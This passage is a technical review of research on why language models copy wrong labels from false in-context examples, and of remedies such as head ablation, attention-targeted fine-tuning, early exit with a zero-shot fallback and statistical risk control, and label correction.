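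The five heads averaged 6.5 on the Unnatural dataset. By comparison, 100 random sets of five heads averaged −0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.41, which puts the chosen heads about 16 standard deviations above the random sets' mean.

This is strong evidence that the heads push toward the wrong label, but weaker evidence of how hard they push. A lead of 6.5 in the final logits would multiply the odds of the wrong label over the right one by about 665. But the lens rescales each head's output to a standard size before multiplying it by the output matrix, so a head with a small output can get a high score. The removal experiment better measures how much the heads matter.

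Halawi and colleagues also removed the 15, 35 and 75 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores (75 is a sixth of all the heads in GPT-J). Performance on Unnatural improved further as they removed more. But they had also ranked the heads on Unnatural, so this test doesn't show whether larger removals carry over to real tasks. The loss of accuracy could grow quickly, because removing five heads already lowers accuracy by about six points on Ethos and TREC, and the lower-ranked heads match the definition less well.

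### Why most of the gap remains

Removing the five heads leaves about 60% of the gap, possibly because the search missed some heads. The search scored heads only by their attention from the last position to the label tokens, so it would miss a head that reads the label from a neighboring token to which an earlier head had copied it. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* gives some evidence that attention is an incomplete guide. It ranks heads by what their outputs contribute to the answer, on questions that share little wording with the passage that answers them. Removing the top 50 heads on this ranking from Qwen3-8B cut a score for overlap with the reference answer from 0.401 to zero, while removing the top 50 on the best attention-based ranking left it at 0.292. Finding a passage is a different task from copying a wrong label, but the two rankings could differ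 in the same way there.

Missed heads in the late layers can't be the whole explanation, though. When Halawi and colleagues switched off every head after layer 16, the average gap was still 16.9 points out of 28.1, which is also about 60%. Much of the gap between correct and false demonstrations has already formed by then. The critical layer is defined as the layer where the gap reaches half its final size, so a repair that acts only after that layer can address roughly the other half. The rest must come from earlier layers, perhaps from heads that infer the task from all the examples together instead of copying any one label.

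As a further explanation, Halawi and colleagues suggest that setting a head's output to zero does damage of its own. Suppose a head's output along some direction is always between 4 and 6, with an average of 5. Zero ablation moves it by at least 4, to a value that never occurs in normal use, while mean ablation moves it by at most 1. For a head whose output averages zero, the two methods are the same.

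The choice between zero and mean ablation can change which head looks important. The LessWrong post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1* examines a feature in Google's small Gemma-2-2b model that responds to repeated patterns, the kind of input that induction heads handle. The two methods gave different heads as the source of that feature, even though induction is among the best-understood behaviors in these models.

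For GPT-J, damage from zeroing the heads is a better explanation for the lost accuracy than for the remaining gap between correct and false demonstrations. If zeroing lowered accuracy by three points on every prompt, the gap would not change. The damage would explain the remaining gap only if it were greater after false demonstrations than after correct ones. It could well explain part of the six-point losses on Ethos and TREC. Halawi and colleagues suggest replacing the heads' outputs with their averages as a next step. The averages would have to come from prompts in which all classes and permutations are equally common, or they would constantly push the model toward one label.

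### How far the result carries to other models

Halawi and colleagues removed individual heads only from GPT-J. GPT-NeoX's prefix-matching scores also rise around the critical layers, but removing five of its late heads would probably not help much, because switching off all of them left its gap almost unchanged.

A related method has transferred poorly. In 2024, Ortu and colleagues proposed modifying a few attention heads to change the balance between a fact the model knows and a contrary statement in its prompt. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) found that this ablation is ineffective in subject areas that were rare in the original dataset, and that its effect varies with the model's architecture, the structure of the prompt and the task. Removing the five GPT-J heads transferred better, since the heads were identified on a toy dataset of plants, sports and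 animals and removing them still had an effect on news and sentiment. But the results were also uneven across the 14 datasets, though less severely.

Newer models have heads that this kind of removal could target. Jiao and colleagues trace how models process a single wrong example among correct ones. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that ablating induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B lowers accuracy with examples to near the zero-shot level. This suggests that in those models the heads that copy also make examples useful, so removing them could remove that benefit too.

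### Retraining the heads

Training can change how much a model copies without deleting any part of it. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* compares a standard model with HAPAX, which is trained in a way that weakens inductive copying. The test used 1,000 sequences of random tokens, each of which starts over partway through, so the next token can be predicted only by copying. HAPAX's accuracy was 66% lower than the standard model's, and a variant's was 89% lower. Weakening copying also hurt other abilities, as HAPAX and the variant did worse on nearly all the tasks whose answer has to come from the prompt. The tests contained no wrong labels, so they don't show whether HAPAX resists false demonstrations.

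A more targeted method redirects the heads. Cho, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning*, train a model on its attention weights and ignore its answers. For each training prompt they first decide which heads count as induction heads. A head qualifies if the share of its attention on the label tokens, measured from the last position, exceeds a threshold

T = k / (k + log n)

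where k is the number of examples and n the number of tokens in the prompt. With four examples and 100 tokens, and a natural logarithm, T is about 0.46. Heads below the threshold get no training signal. For the others the quantity that training reduces is

loss = A · (attention to wrong labels) + B · (sum over the right labels of 1 − attention)

A label is "right" if it matches the correct answer to the current question. The weights start at A = 0.5 and B = 1, and the procedure adjusts them during training to keep the number of induction heads stable. If one right label gets 0.5 of a head's attention and one wrong label gets 0.3, the loss is 0.5 × 0.3 + 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.65. Moving 0.2 of the attention from the wrong label to the right one lowers the loss to 0.5 × 0.1 + 1 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.35. Training changes only the matrices that determine where each head attends, and 512 prompts are enough.

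Cho and colleagues tested nine models on eight classification datasets. Average accuracy rose in all nine, for example from 66.6% to 80.2% in an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. The drawback appears on tasks other than the one used for training. The next table compares the method with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains on the model's answers. The four models in the table ran in a compressed 4-bit form, so the Llama 3 figures there differ from those above.

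| Model | Unmodified | Attention training, same task | Attention training, other tasks | Ordinary fine-tuning, same task | Ordinary fine-tuning, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 66.0 | 72.5 | 64.3 | 78.3 | 61.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 15B | 72.6 | 78.2 | 67.2 | 78.3 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 33B | 75.3 | 79.6 | 65.0 | 82.1 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3, 56B | 71.0 | 79.5 | 67.3 | 82.8 | 64.9 |

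Attention training lowers scores on other tasks by 1.7 to 10.3 points. Ordinary fine-tuning lowers them more, but in Qwen2.5 the loss from attention training is still more than twice the gain. Cho and colleagues attribute the loss to changes in induction heads that many tasks use, rather than in heads that only one task uses.

The test most relevant to false demonstrations uses prompts in which the correct label never appears, so copying a label from them always gives a wrong answer. The unmodified model scored 13% on these prompts, compared with 47% when given no examples. After attention training, accuracy on these prompts was above the zero-shot level, and the induction heads were almost inactive.

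Whether the method would help against permuted labels depends on what the heads learn in training. When the labels in a training prompt are correct, a head can lower the loss by attending either to the labels of examples that resemble the question or to the labels that would correctly answer it. These are the same tokens, so the training doesn't favor either strategy. In the "carrot" prompt they are different tokens. A head that matches similar examples would attend to "sport" after "onions" and "tomato", and more strongly than before the training. A head that matches correct answers would attend to "plant/vegetable" after "horse" and "eagle", and would recover the right label even though every example is mislabeled.

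## Stopping when the model is confident, with a fallback to no examples

Halawi and colleagues stopped at the same layer for every prompt, and they appear to have picked that layer after seeing the results. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, by Andrea Wynn and colleagues, describes a system that decides when to stop for each prompt. If the model never becomes confident, the system discards the examples and answers zero-shot. Its only setting is a confidence threshold, which the researchers choose on separate labelled data. Their procedure comes with a statistical guarantee that, averaged over prompts, accuracy falls below the zero-shot level by no more than a limit the user sets. The guarantee held in all their tests. Accuracy can still fall by much more on prompts with false examples, because gains on other prompts can offset those losses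 in the average.

### The exit rule

At each layer the system applies the model's own output matrix, as the logit lens does, and keeps only the scores of the permitted labels. It turns these scores into probabilities, and the largest one is the model's confidence at that layer. The threshold λ is a number between 0 and 1, and the rule has three steps:

1. Run the next layer and compute the confidence.
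2. If the confidence is at least λ, output the top label and stop. Otherwise return to step 1.
3. If even the last layer falls short of λ, delete the examples, run the whole model on the question alone, and output that answer.

Step 3 is new. Earlier confidence-based exits were meant to save computation. CALM, from *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022), exits once its confidence in a token passes a threshold, and uses the full model's prediction if no layer reaches the threshold. That is a poor fallback when the examples are false, because the full model copies them most.

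Here are invented probabilities for the film-review prompt with swapped labels, in a model that can exit at only five layers. The right answer is "Negative".

| Layer | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 24 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 28 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 32 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

With λ = 0.7, the model exits at layer 20 and answers "Negative". With λ = 0.8, it continues to layer 32 and answers "Positive", which is wrong. With λ = 0.9, no layer qualifies, so the model answers without the examples and says "Negative". A stricter threshold is not always safer. Copying a wrong label can make the model confident, so a fairly high threshold may reject a correct answer with lower confidence in the middle layers but accept a wrong answer with higher confidence later. Wynn and colleagues found that, in many of their models and datasets, the average loss rises over some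 ranges of λ and falls over others.

Measuring confidence by the gap between the two highest probabilities, or by the entropy of all of them, made no significant difference. Correcting the label probabilities for the model's bias towards certain answers, using the technique from *Calibrate Before Use*, did matter, because without it accuracy and confidence fluctuated too much from layer to layer.

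### A loss measured against the zero-shot answer

To choose λ, the researchers need a number that expresses how much harm the context did. For each question they take

loss = (error with the context and early exit) − (error of the full model without the context)

where an error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

| Answer with context | Zero-shot answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0 |
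| Wrong | Right | +1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |

The risk is the average loss over all prompts. It equals zero-shot accuracy minus accuracy with the context, so a risk of 0.05 means the system scores five percentage points below zero-shot, and −0.10 means ten points above.

Earlier work on early exit measured the loss against the full model on the same prompt. *Fast yet Safe* (Jazbec, Timans and colleagues, 2024) includes a version for unlabelled data that counts every disagreement with the full model as an error. When the examples in the prompt are false, this can count a correct answer as an error. For example, if layer 20 correctly predicts "Negative" but the full model copies "Positive" from the examples, the loss penalises layer 20's prediction.

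Wynn and colleagues chose the zero-shot model as their reference because developers test it extensively before release, whereas no one can test every context that users might supply. But the reference is only as good as the model's parametric knowledge. On the duplicate-question task, Krishna Kumar's Llama model did far better with flipped examples than with none, so a guarantee of staying near zero-shot performance would be worth very little there.

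### How calibration data sets the threshold

An obvious way to choose λ is to try many values on labelled data and keep one whose average loss is under the limit. This has the same flaw as picking the best exit layer in hindsight. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice as a series of statistical tests. The procedure starts from a finished model and a calibration set, which is labelled data set aside for this purpose:

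1. Fix a limit α on the risk, a tolerated failure probability δ, and a list of N candidate thresholds.
2. For each candidate, assume that its true risk is above α. This is the hypothesis that the data must overturn.
3. Compute the candidate's average loss r on the n calibration prompts.
4. Compute a p-value, which bounds the probability of an average as low as r if the assumption were true.
5. Keep the candidates with a p-value of at most δ/N. Dividing by N (the Bonferroni correction) compensates for testing N candidates at once.
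6. Use any of the survivors. The user may choose among them with the same data, for example by taking the one that saves the most computation.

For losses between 0 and 1, and r below α, the p-value is the smaller of two numbers:

exp(−n · h(r, α)) and e · P(B ≤ n·r, rounded up)

Here h(r, α) = r·log(r/α) + (1 − r)·log((1 − r)/(1 − α)), e is about 2.718, and B is the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. Both expressions hold for any model and any distribution of losses.

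The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every surviving threshold has a true risk of at most α. This probability is over random draws of the calibration set. If δ is 10% and 100 teams each drew their own set, we would expect at most about ten of them to end up with a threshold whose true risk exceeds α. The guarantee does not give the probability that a particular answer is right.

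Other risk-control methods need less data but assume that the risk moves in one direction as the threshold changes. Jazbec and colleagues justify this by assuming that accuracy improves on average from one exit to the next, which held in their tests on image classifiers. Overthinking violates this assumption, so Wynn and colleagues used *Learn then Test*.

The up-and-down pattern also affects how to run the tests. Dividing δ by N makes each test needlessly strict when N is large, so Angelopoulos and colleagues offer an alternative: the user orders the candidates in advance, tests each at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. The natural starting point here would be a threshold so high that the system always answers zero-shot. In the film-review example, testing down from 0.9 would stop when 0.8 failed and never reach 0.7, even though 0.7 works. A version in the same paper, which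 uses several starting points and tests each at a stricter level, could avoid this.

### Keeping the negative losses

The p-value formula requires losses between 0 and 1, but the loss relative to zero-shot can be −1. CALM clipped negative losses to zero. Suppose that among 100 prompts the context makes 15 correct answers wrong, corrects 20 wrong answers and leaves 65 unchanged. The average loss is (15 − 20)/100 = −0.05, so the context helps overall. After clipping, the average is 0.15, three times a limit of 0.05, so the threshold fails.

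Wynn and colleagues instead move the whole scale. For a loss between a and b they compute

new loss = (loss − a)/(b − a) and new limit = (limit − a)/(b − a)

With a = −1 and b = 1, a loss of −1 becomes 0, a loss of 0 becomes 0.5, and a loss of 1 stays 1. A limit of 0.05 becomes (0.05 + 1)/2 = 0.525. In the example with 100 prompts, the new average loss is (20 × 0 + 65 × 0.5 + 15 × 1)/100 = 0.475, which is below the new limit. The same linear formula converts the losses and the limit, so the new average is below the new limit exactly when the old average is below the old limit. A guarantee on the new scale therefore also holds on the original scale.

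The wider scale has a price in data. With a limit of 0.05, 20 candidate thresholds and δ = 10%, each candidate needs a p-value of at most 0.005. Putting the rescaled numbers into the formula gives the worst average loss that still passes:

| Calibration prompts | Highest average loss that passes |
|---|---|
| 100 | −0.26 |
| 1,000 | −0.044 |
| 10,000 | +0.021 |

With 1,000 prompts, the system has to beat zero-shot by 4.4 points on the calibration data for the test to certify that it is at most 5 points worse. A threshold that always falls back to the zero-shot answer would fail the test, even though its loss is zero on every prompt, because the formula uses only the average loss and allows for the widest possible spread around it. This failure is harmless in practice because answering zero-shot doesn't need to be certified.

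Under clipping, the same test with 1,000 prompts passes any threshold at which the context spoils no more than 30 answers, regardless of how many it rescues. Either treatment can be the stricter one. If the context spoils 100 answers and rescues 200, only rescaling passes the threshold, whereas if it spoils 20 and rescues none, only clipping does. Rescaling has the advantage where examples often help, as they did in Wynn and colleagues' experiments.

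### What Wynn and colleagues tested

The classification experiments cover eight tasks: film reviews (SST-2), financial news sentiment, news topics, question types, the toy Unnatural dataset, and three sets of tweets about hate speech, atheism and feminism. The four models are Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and a LayerSkip version of each, which was trained further to make its intermediate layers' predictions more useful. The researchers used a random half of each dataset for calibration and the other half for testing. In the main experiments, half of the prompts had correct demonstrations and half had permuted labels.

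They also replaced the real labels with arbitrary words, because the models had apparently memorised these public datasets, so with the original labels the zero-shot answer was often as good as the answer after correct examples. For news topics, they instructed the models to output "river" for world news, "stone" for sports, "cloud" for business and "chair" for science and technology.

This makes the test different from the A/B labels that Halawi and colleagues used, where only the examples defined what each letter meant. Here the instruction defines the labels, which the fallback requires because the model must know what they mean without seeing examples. A permuted example also contradicts the explicit instruction, which makes it much clearer that the examples are wrong.

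A ninth task uses SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, to test answers longer than one token. Some questions come with a passage that contains the answer, and others with a passage that contains a plausible but wrong one. The researchers tested T5-Large, a Google model that predates current chat systems. The dataset has no correct answers for the questions with misleading passages, so they had GPT-5 write up to five for each and scored T5-Large against those. Any error by GPT-5 would therefore be treated as a correct answer, and some of the questions may have no good answer.

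### Results

The measured risk, averaged over 100 repetitions, stayed under the limit for every model, task and limit that the researchers tried. It also stayed under the limit when they changed the share of prompts with false examples to 5%, 10%, 25% and 90%. In each case the calibration and test prompts had the same mix. Since the theorem guarantees this result for random halves of one dataset, the experiments mainly confirm that the implementation is correct. They are weaker evidence about prompts from other sources.

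Speed was a side benefit, but rescaling saved much more computation than clipping. At a limit of 0.05, the system ran 53% fewer layers on average across the classification tasks and models, and up to 81.8% fewer on SQuAD 2.0. Clipping is more cautious because a clipped loss doesn't count the benefit of rescued answers, so fewer thresholds meet the limit and the system stops early less often.

The fallback was rare. On SQuAD 2.0 the system answered zero-shot on 3.0% of the misleading questions and 0.9% of the answerable ones. When it did so on a misleading question, the zero-shot answer was better than the early-exit answer 71% of the time. Wynn and colleagues take this as evidence that the system intervenes when it should, and the rates do differ in the expected direction. At these rates, 1,000 misleading and 1,000 answerable questions would produce 39 fallbacks, 30 of them on misleading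 questions.

But the system would still base its answers on the other 970 misleading passages, and the fallback would improve about 21 answers in 1,000. A low fallback rate is fine if the early exits are correct, but these figures don't show whether they are. The rate may be low partly because of how the researchers extended the rule to answers with several tokens. They considered falling back when no token has a confident layer, when any token lacks one, or when the average confidence is too low. They chose the first option, so a single confident token, perhaps an easy one such as "the", is enough to keep an answer that the model was unsure about.

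The fallback rate is also too low for fallback to be the main reason that risk stays controlled on SQuAD 2.0. T5-Large presumably answers few of these questions correctly without a passage, so staying near its zero-shot performance would be easy. Helpful passages would then produce many losses of −1, and misleading ones could spoil only the few answers that the model would have got right without a passage.

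### What an average guarantee permits

The limit applies to the average over all prompts, so it constrains the losses on false examples only in combination with the gains on correct ones. Suppose half the prompts have correct examples and gain 20 points over zero-shot, a loss of −0.20. If x is the loss on the other half, a limit of 0.05 requires

0.5 × (−0.20) + 0.5 × x ≤ 0.05

which gives x ≤ 0.30. The system could score 30 points below zero-shot on every prompt with false examples and the guarantee would still hold. If correct examples brought no gain, the cap would be 10 points. More useful examples leave room for more harm.

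The cap also rises as false examples become rarer. The next table assumes the same limit and the same 20-point gain on the remaining prompts, and adds the cap under clipping. Clipped losses are never negative, so gains on other prompts cannot offset them.

| Share of prompts with false examples | Largest permitted loss on them, rescaled (points) | Largest permitted loss on them, clipped (points) |
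|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 10 |
| 25% | 80 | 20 |
| 10% | No cap | 50 |

At a share of 10%, the calculation for the rescaled loss gives a limit of 230 points, more than any system could lose. Even the limit of 80 points at 25% would usually not restrict the loss, since the loss cannot exceed the zero-shot accuracy. In everyday use most examples are probably right, which is when the average constrains the bad cases least.

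These are the worst cases that the guarantee allows. Wynn and colleagues also measured the risk separately for prompts with correct examples and prompts with false ones. On some datasets they found a threshold that worked for both. On others, a threshold that kept the benefit of correct examples let through more harm from false ones. They recommend the clipped loss to users who care more about harmful prompts than about accuracy gains or speed. Even with this loss, the risk on prompts with false examples alone sometimes exceeded the limit, which is consistent with the last column of the table. Their plots of accuracy against λ are more encouraging. On most datasets, some thresholds beat the full model after false demonstrations and gave up no more than 5% of the accuracy gained from correct ones. A threshold can beat the full model after false demonstrations, however, and still be well below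 zero-shot accuracy.

No method can guarantee a limit for every prompt without further assumptions. *High probability risk control under covariate shift* (2025) notes this for conformal prediction, a related family of guarantees, and suggests versions that hold within chosen groups of inputs or classes as a workable compromise. Wynn and colleagues suggest something similar as future work, but say it is difficult because nobody knows in advance which prompts have false examples.

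That difficulty may be smaller than it looks. The researchers permuted the labels in the calibration prompts, so they know which ones are false, and the system uses the same λ for all prompts. *Learn then Test* can also control several risks at once. A user could therefore require each threshold to pass two tests, one on prompts with correct examples and one on prompts with false ones. If both risks are under 0.05, so is the risk of any mixture of the two, and the user would no longer need to guess how common false examples are. The drawback is that each test would have only part of the calibration data, and if the two kinds of prompt favor different thresholds, the only one that passes both tests might be one that always answers zero-shot.

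### When the guarantee applies

The calibration prompts have to match the prompts the system will meet in use, including the questions, the kind of mistakes in the examples, and how often those mistakes occur. The system from the arithmetic above loses 30 points on false examples and gains 20 on correct ones. If 80% of the prompts had false examples instead of the expected 50%, its risk would be 0.8 × 0.30 − 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.20, four times the limit. The tests with other proportions don't address this, because they changed the calibration mix along with the test mix. An attacker could also break the match by writing misleading examples on purpose.

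One response is to keep adjusting the threshold after deployment. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (Bajpai and Hanawal, 2025) does this without labels, using a bandit algorithm, which tries out thresholds and gradually favours those that earn the highest reward. The reward combines the certainty and reliability of a prediction with a penalty for needlessly late exits. Bajpai and Hanawal report that models ran 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast, with a performance drop of under 2% compared with the full model. They don't compare against the zero-shot answer, so their result doesn't show that the method would protect against false examples.

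A second condition is that the system never exits in the first half of the network. In Llama-2-7B, the earliest exit is therefore layer 16, which on some datasets comes after the critical layer. The system may then exit after the examples have begun to do harm, and only the fallback removes their influence completely.

All the answers in these experiments are short. The classification tasks need a choice among a few labels, and SQuAD 2.0 answers are usually a name or a brief phrase. Confidence in each token is less informative about a long response, as Kaplan's arithmetic problems showed. Wynn and colleagues also kept correct and false examples in separate prompts, so they did not test what happens when one prompt contains both.

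## One wrong example among several correct ones

Someone who writes eight examples by hand is more likely to get one wrong than all eight, and the seven correct examples then give a model enough information to reject the error. Jiao and colleagues tested whether language models do reject it, using tasks that a model can learn only from its examples. One wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average. Switching off a few attention heads recovered some of the loss, but only a little in the larger models. Other researchers, who repair the examples before giving them to the model, report bigger gains, but mostly on prompts with many more wrong labels.

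### Tasks with no zero-shot answer

In the task called operator induction, a question mark stands for plus, minus or times, and the model has to work out which. One of the prompts has these four examples:

| Problem | Answer in the prompt | Operation that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 8 ? 6 | 14 | plus |
| 3 ? 5 | 8 | plus |
| 7 ? 2 | 5 | minus |
| 9 ? 4 | 13 | plus |
| 6 ? 3 | (left blank for the model) | |

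Three examples point to addition, which gives 9, and one points to subtraction, which gives 3. The other task uses invented words. Three examples translate "zandolex" as purple and one translates it as blue, and the model has to give the colour of a new phrase that begins with "zandolex".

The tests used two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion. Without examples, the four models scored 32 to 42% on operator induction, where guessing gives 33%, and 3 to 8% on the invented words. With four correct examples, they scored 83 to 99% on operator induction and 82 to 99% on the invented words.

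Early exit and head removal work by letting the model answer from its parametric knowledge, which doesn't include the meaning of "zandolex". The zero-shot fallback in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* would replace an answer partly based on the wrong example with a guess. A repair for these tasks has to keep the information from the correct examples and discard what came from the wrong one.

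### What a single error does

Jiao and colleagues corrupted one example at a time, at each position in turn, in prompts with up to eight examples. With four examples, there were 720 comparisons for operator induction and 1,200 for the invented words. The largest drop in accuracy was 58 points, on operator induction. Accuracy still fell with eight examples, seven of them correct. The same error also reduced accuracy more at some positions than at others, although every example provides the same amount of evidence.

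The problem persisted even though the prompts asked all four models to think step by step and the Qwen3 models ran in their extended thinking mode.

When the corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one in operator induction, the new answer followed the corrupted rule in 81% of cases for Qwen3-4B and 71% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama. A model that picked at random between the two wrong operations would match the corrupted rule about half the time.

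Even so, deleting the examples would usually be worse. If Qwen3-4B lost the average 16 points from its 99%, it would still be at 83%, compared with 37% zero-shot. Only a loss close to the 58-point maximum would bring it down to the zero-shot level.

Jiao and colleagues used two methods to see where the wrong rule enters the computation. One was a linear probe, a simple classifier that they trained to detect from the residual stream whether a given operation occurs among the examples. In the early-to-middle layers, the probes detected both the correct and the corrupted operation. This is weaker evidence of an internal conflict than it sounds, because both operations do occur in the prompt and a model that read it perfectly would register both.

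They also applied the logit lens, after changing the question so that the model had to name the operation. Neither operation had much probability until the late layers. In the last layer shown, the correct operation had a probability of 0.53 with clean examples and 0.39 with one corrupted example, while the corrupted operation had 0 and 0.22. The correct operation stayed more likely than the corrupted one throughout the late layers, by a factor that tended to grow with depth. In GPT-J with permuted labels, by contrast, the late layers shifted away from the right answer. Stopping at an earlier layer would probably not help here, since no intermediate layer gives a better answer than the last one.

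One possible reason a single error matters so much is that a model combines all its examples instead of going with the majority. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, report results consistent with this from small transformers trained from scratch on linear regression. The models coped fairly well when every answer in the prompt had a little random error. With "salt and pepper" noise, which leaves most answers exact and shifts a few, they did worse than simple baselines. The researchers compare this behaviour to regularised least squares, a method in which every data point affects the result, so a few bad ones can distort it. These models processed only numbers, so the parallel with language models is loose.

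### Two kinds of heads

Jiao and colleagues propose that the failure has two stages. Some heads in the early-to-middle layers bring in the corrupted information, and some heads in the late layers then give it too much weight. They call the early ones vulnerability heads and the late ones susceptible heads, and use a separate score to find each kind.

A vulnerability head attends strongly to one example and changes its output a lot when that example is wrong. Both measurements come from the position just before the answer:

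A = attention from that position to the example, averaged over the example's tokens

S = length of (output with the example corrupted − output with it correct) / length of (output with it correct)

vulnerability score = A × S

Suppose a head puts 30% of its attention on a six-token example, so A is 0.05. If its output vector has length 10 and the corruption moves it by 4, S is 0.4 and the score is 0.02. If the corruption moved the output by only 0.5, the score would be 0.0025. The researchers multiply A and S because the two were only weakly correlated across all heads.

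The score for susceptible heads uses the direct effect of a head's output on the final logits. For each head, take its support for the correct operation minus its support for the corrupted one:

susceptibility = (this difference with all examples correct) − (this difference with one example corrupted)

If a head adds 1.2 to the logit for "plus" and 0.2 to "minus" on a clean prompt, the difference is 1.0. If it adds 0.5 and 0.9 on the corrupted prompt, the difference is −0.4, and the head's score is 1.0 − (−0.4) = 1.4.

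This score measures how much a head's difference changes, not which answer the head ends up favouring. A head whose difference drops from 3.0 to 1.6 also scores 1.4, yet it still favours "plus", so removing it would reduce support for the right answer. Susceptible heads, unlike false induction heads, may therefore include both harmful heads and useful ones that have weakened.

### What removing the heads gained

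The table shows how accuracy on operator induction with one corrupted example changed after the researchers switched off the top 5, 8 or 10 heads of each kind. The changes are relative, so a 10% gain would raise accuracy from 70% to 77%.

| Model | Heads removed | 5 heads | 8 heads | 10 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | Vulnerability | +1.6% | +4.9% | +8.5% |
| | Susceptible | +10.3% | +8.4% | +8.2% |
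| | Random | −0.9% | −2.3% | −4.7% |
| Qwen3, 4B | Vulnerability | +1.9% | +0.9% | +1.6% |
| | Susceptible | +1.6% | +1.9% | +1.9% |
| | Random | −0.4% | −2.1% | −4.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Vulnerability | 0.0% | +11.1% | +8.2% |
| | Susceptible | +0.9% | +4.3% | +1.3% |
| | Random | −0.7% | −2.2% | −4.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Vulnerability | +3.9% | +4.6% | +2.0% |
| | Susceptible | +1.3% | +2.0% | +1.4% |
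| | Random | −0.9% | −2.6% | −4.9% |

The improvement of over 10% reported in the abstract appears in only two of the 24 targeted entries, both in the smaller models. In Qwen3-4B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama, every gain is between 0.9% and 4.6%. Most of the targeted entries have a stated uncertainty of 1.2 to 1.6, and in the larger Llama every gain from removing susceptible heads is less than twice its uncertainty.

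The gains are smaller still in percentage points. If Qwen3-0.6B fell by the average 16 points from its 84% with four clean examples, a 10.3% relative gain would raise it from 68% to 75%, recovering almost half of the loss. The same calculation for Qwen3-4B gives a rise from 83% to 84.6%, which would recover a tenth of the loss.

The comparison with random heads shows that the scores are informative. Removing ten random heads lowered every model's performance by more than 4%, whereas removing ten chosen ones always improved it. But a user would compare the modified model with the unmodified one, and in the larger models most of that improvement is close to noise.

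Jiao and colleagues report accuracy on clean prompts only for the unmodified models, so their results don't show whether removing vulnerability heads lowers accuracy when every example is correct. That is the most important possible drawback, because these tasks depend entirely on the examples, and vulnerability heads are by definition heads that attend to examples and respond to what they contain. If removing them raised accuracy by 1.6 points with one corrupted example and lowered it by 1 point when all were correct, the modification would improve average accuracy only if more than 38% of prompts contained an error.

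A further limitation is that both scores are measured at a single position at the end of the prompt, but the models then write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning before they answer. A head that picks up the wrong rule partway through the reasoning could have a low score. For Qwen3-4B, the researchers also measured the model's uncertainty about its next token during the reasoning, and one corrupted example raised the average entropy from 0.095 to 0.116. Masking the top five vulnerability heads lowered it to 0.115, and masking the top five susceptible heads lowered it to 0.112, so most of the added uncertainty remained.

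### Whether the heads carry over

Of the 20 heads in Qwen3-4B with the highest susceptibility on operator induction, 10 were also in the top 20 on the invented words. For vulnerability heads, the overlap was 4. Both overlaps are well above chance, since two random sets of 20 from the model's more than a thousand heads would share fewer than one on average.

The researchers then removed the ten most susceptible heads found on the invented words and tested the models on operator induction. Accuracy with a corrupted example rose by 3.8% on average over the four models. Removing ten heads found on operator induction itself raised it by 3.2% on average. The difference is within the noise, but there is no sign that choosing the heads on another task made the result worse. This is the best evidence that the late heads do something general, though both tasks come from the same small family of artificial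 puzzles.

### Correcting the labels first

A user can also repair the prompt without changing the model. This is easiest when the examples come from a large labelled collection in which some labels are wrong. Kang, Son and colleagues (2024) tested this in *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels* on paraphrase detection (MRPC), five-grade film-review sentiment (SST-5) and hate speech in tweets. They flipped between 0 and 50% of the labels at random and retrieved ten relevant examples for each question.

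Their method, rectification, trains a second model to correct the labels. The researchers take a clean subset, 10% of the training data, and deliberately add errors to it. They then fine-tune a version of GPT-2 to read examples with faulty labels and write out the right labels in order. The corrected examples go into the main model's prompt. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters) on paraphrase detection.

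| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels left alone | 78.4 | 76.0 | 75.5 | 67.9 | 47.8 | 51.5 |
| Labels corrected | 78.4 | 77.7 | 77.2 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 76.2 |

Correction adds almost 25 points when half the labels are wrong. When an average of one in ten is wrong, it adds 1.7 points, because the errors had lowered the score by only 2.4. A single error does far less harm here than in operator induction, presumably because the model already has some idea of what a paraphrase is.

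The corrector often makes mistakes. When 10% of the labels are flipped, correction raises label accuracy from 90% to 90.3% on paraphrase detection and 95.1% on tweets, but lowers it to 67.3% on film reviews. On reviews, it makes the labels less accurate unless more than about a third of them are wrong to begin with. GPT-Neo's accuracy on reviews still improved, from 33.6% to 36.8% with one of the two retrieval methods. This may be because the corrector's mistakes are mild, such as "bad" for "terrible", whereas a random flip can turn "great" into "terrible".

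Kang and colleagues also tried simpler repairs using a separate classifier, BERT, trained on the same clean subset. Replacing every label with the classifier's prediction was a steady baseline, but discarding the examples whose labels the classifier flagged as doubtful could sharply reduce accuracy. On paraphrase detection with nearest-neighbour retrieval, discarding examples lowered GPT-Neo's accuracy from 70.3% to 44.6% even when none of the labels were wrong. The researchers attribute this drop to the classifier's imperfections.

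All of these repairs need the clean subset, which has about 367 examples for paraphrase detection. A user could also draw the ten demonstrations directly from that subset, but the baselines don't include this option.

### Choosing better examples

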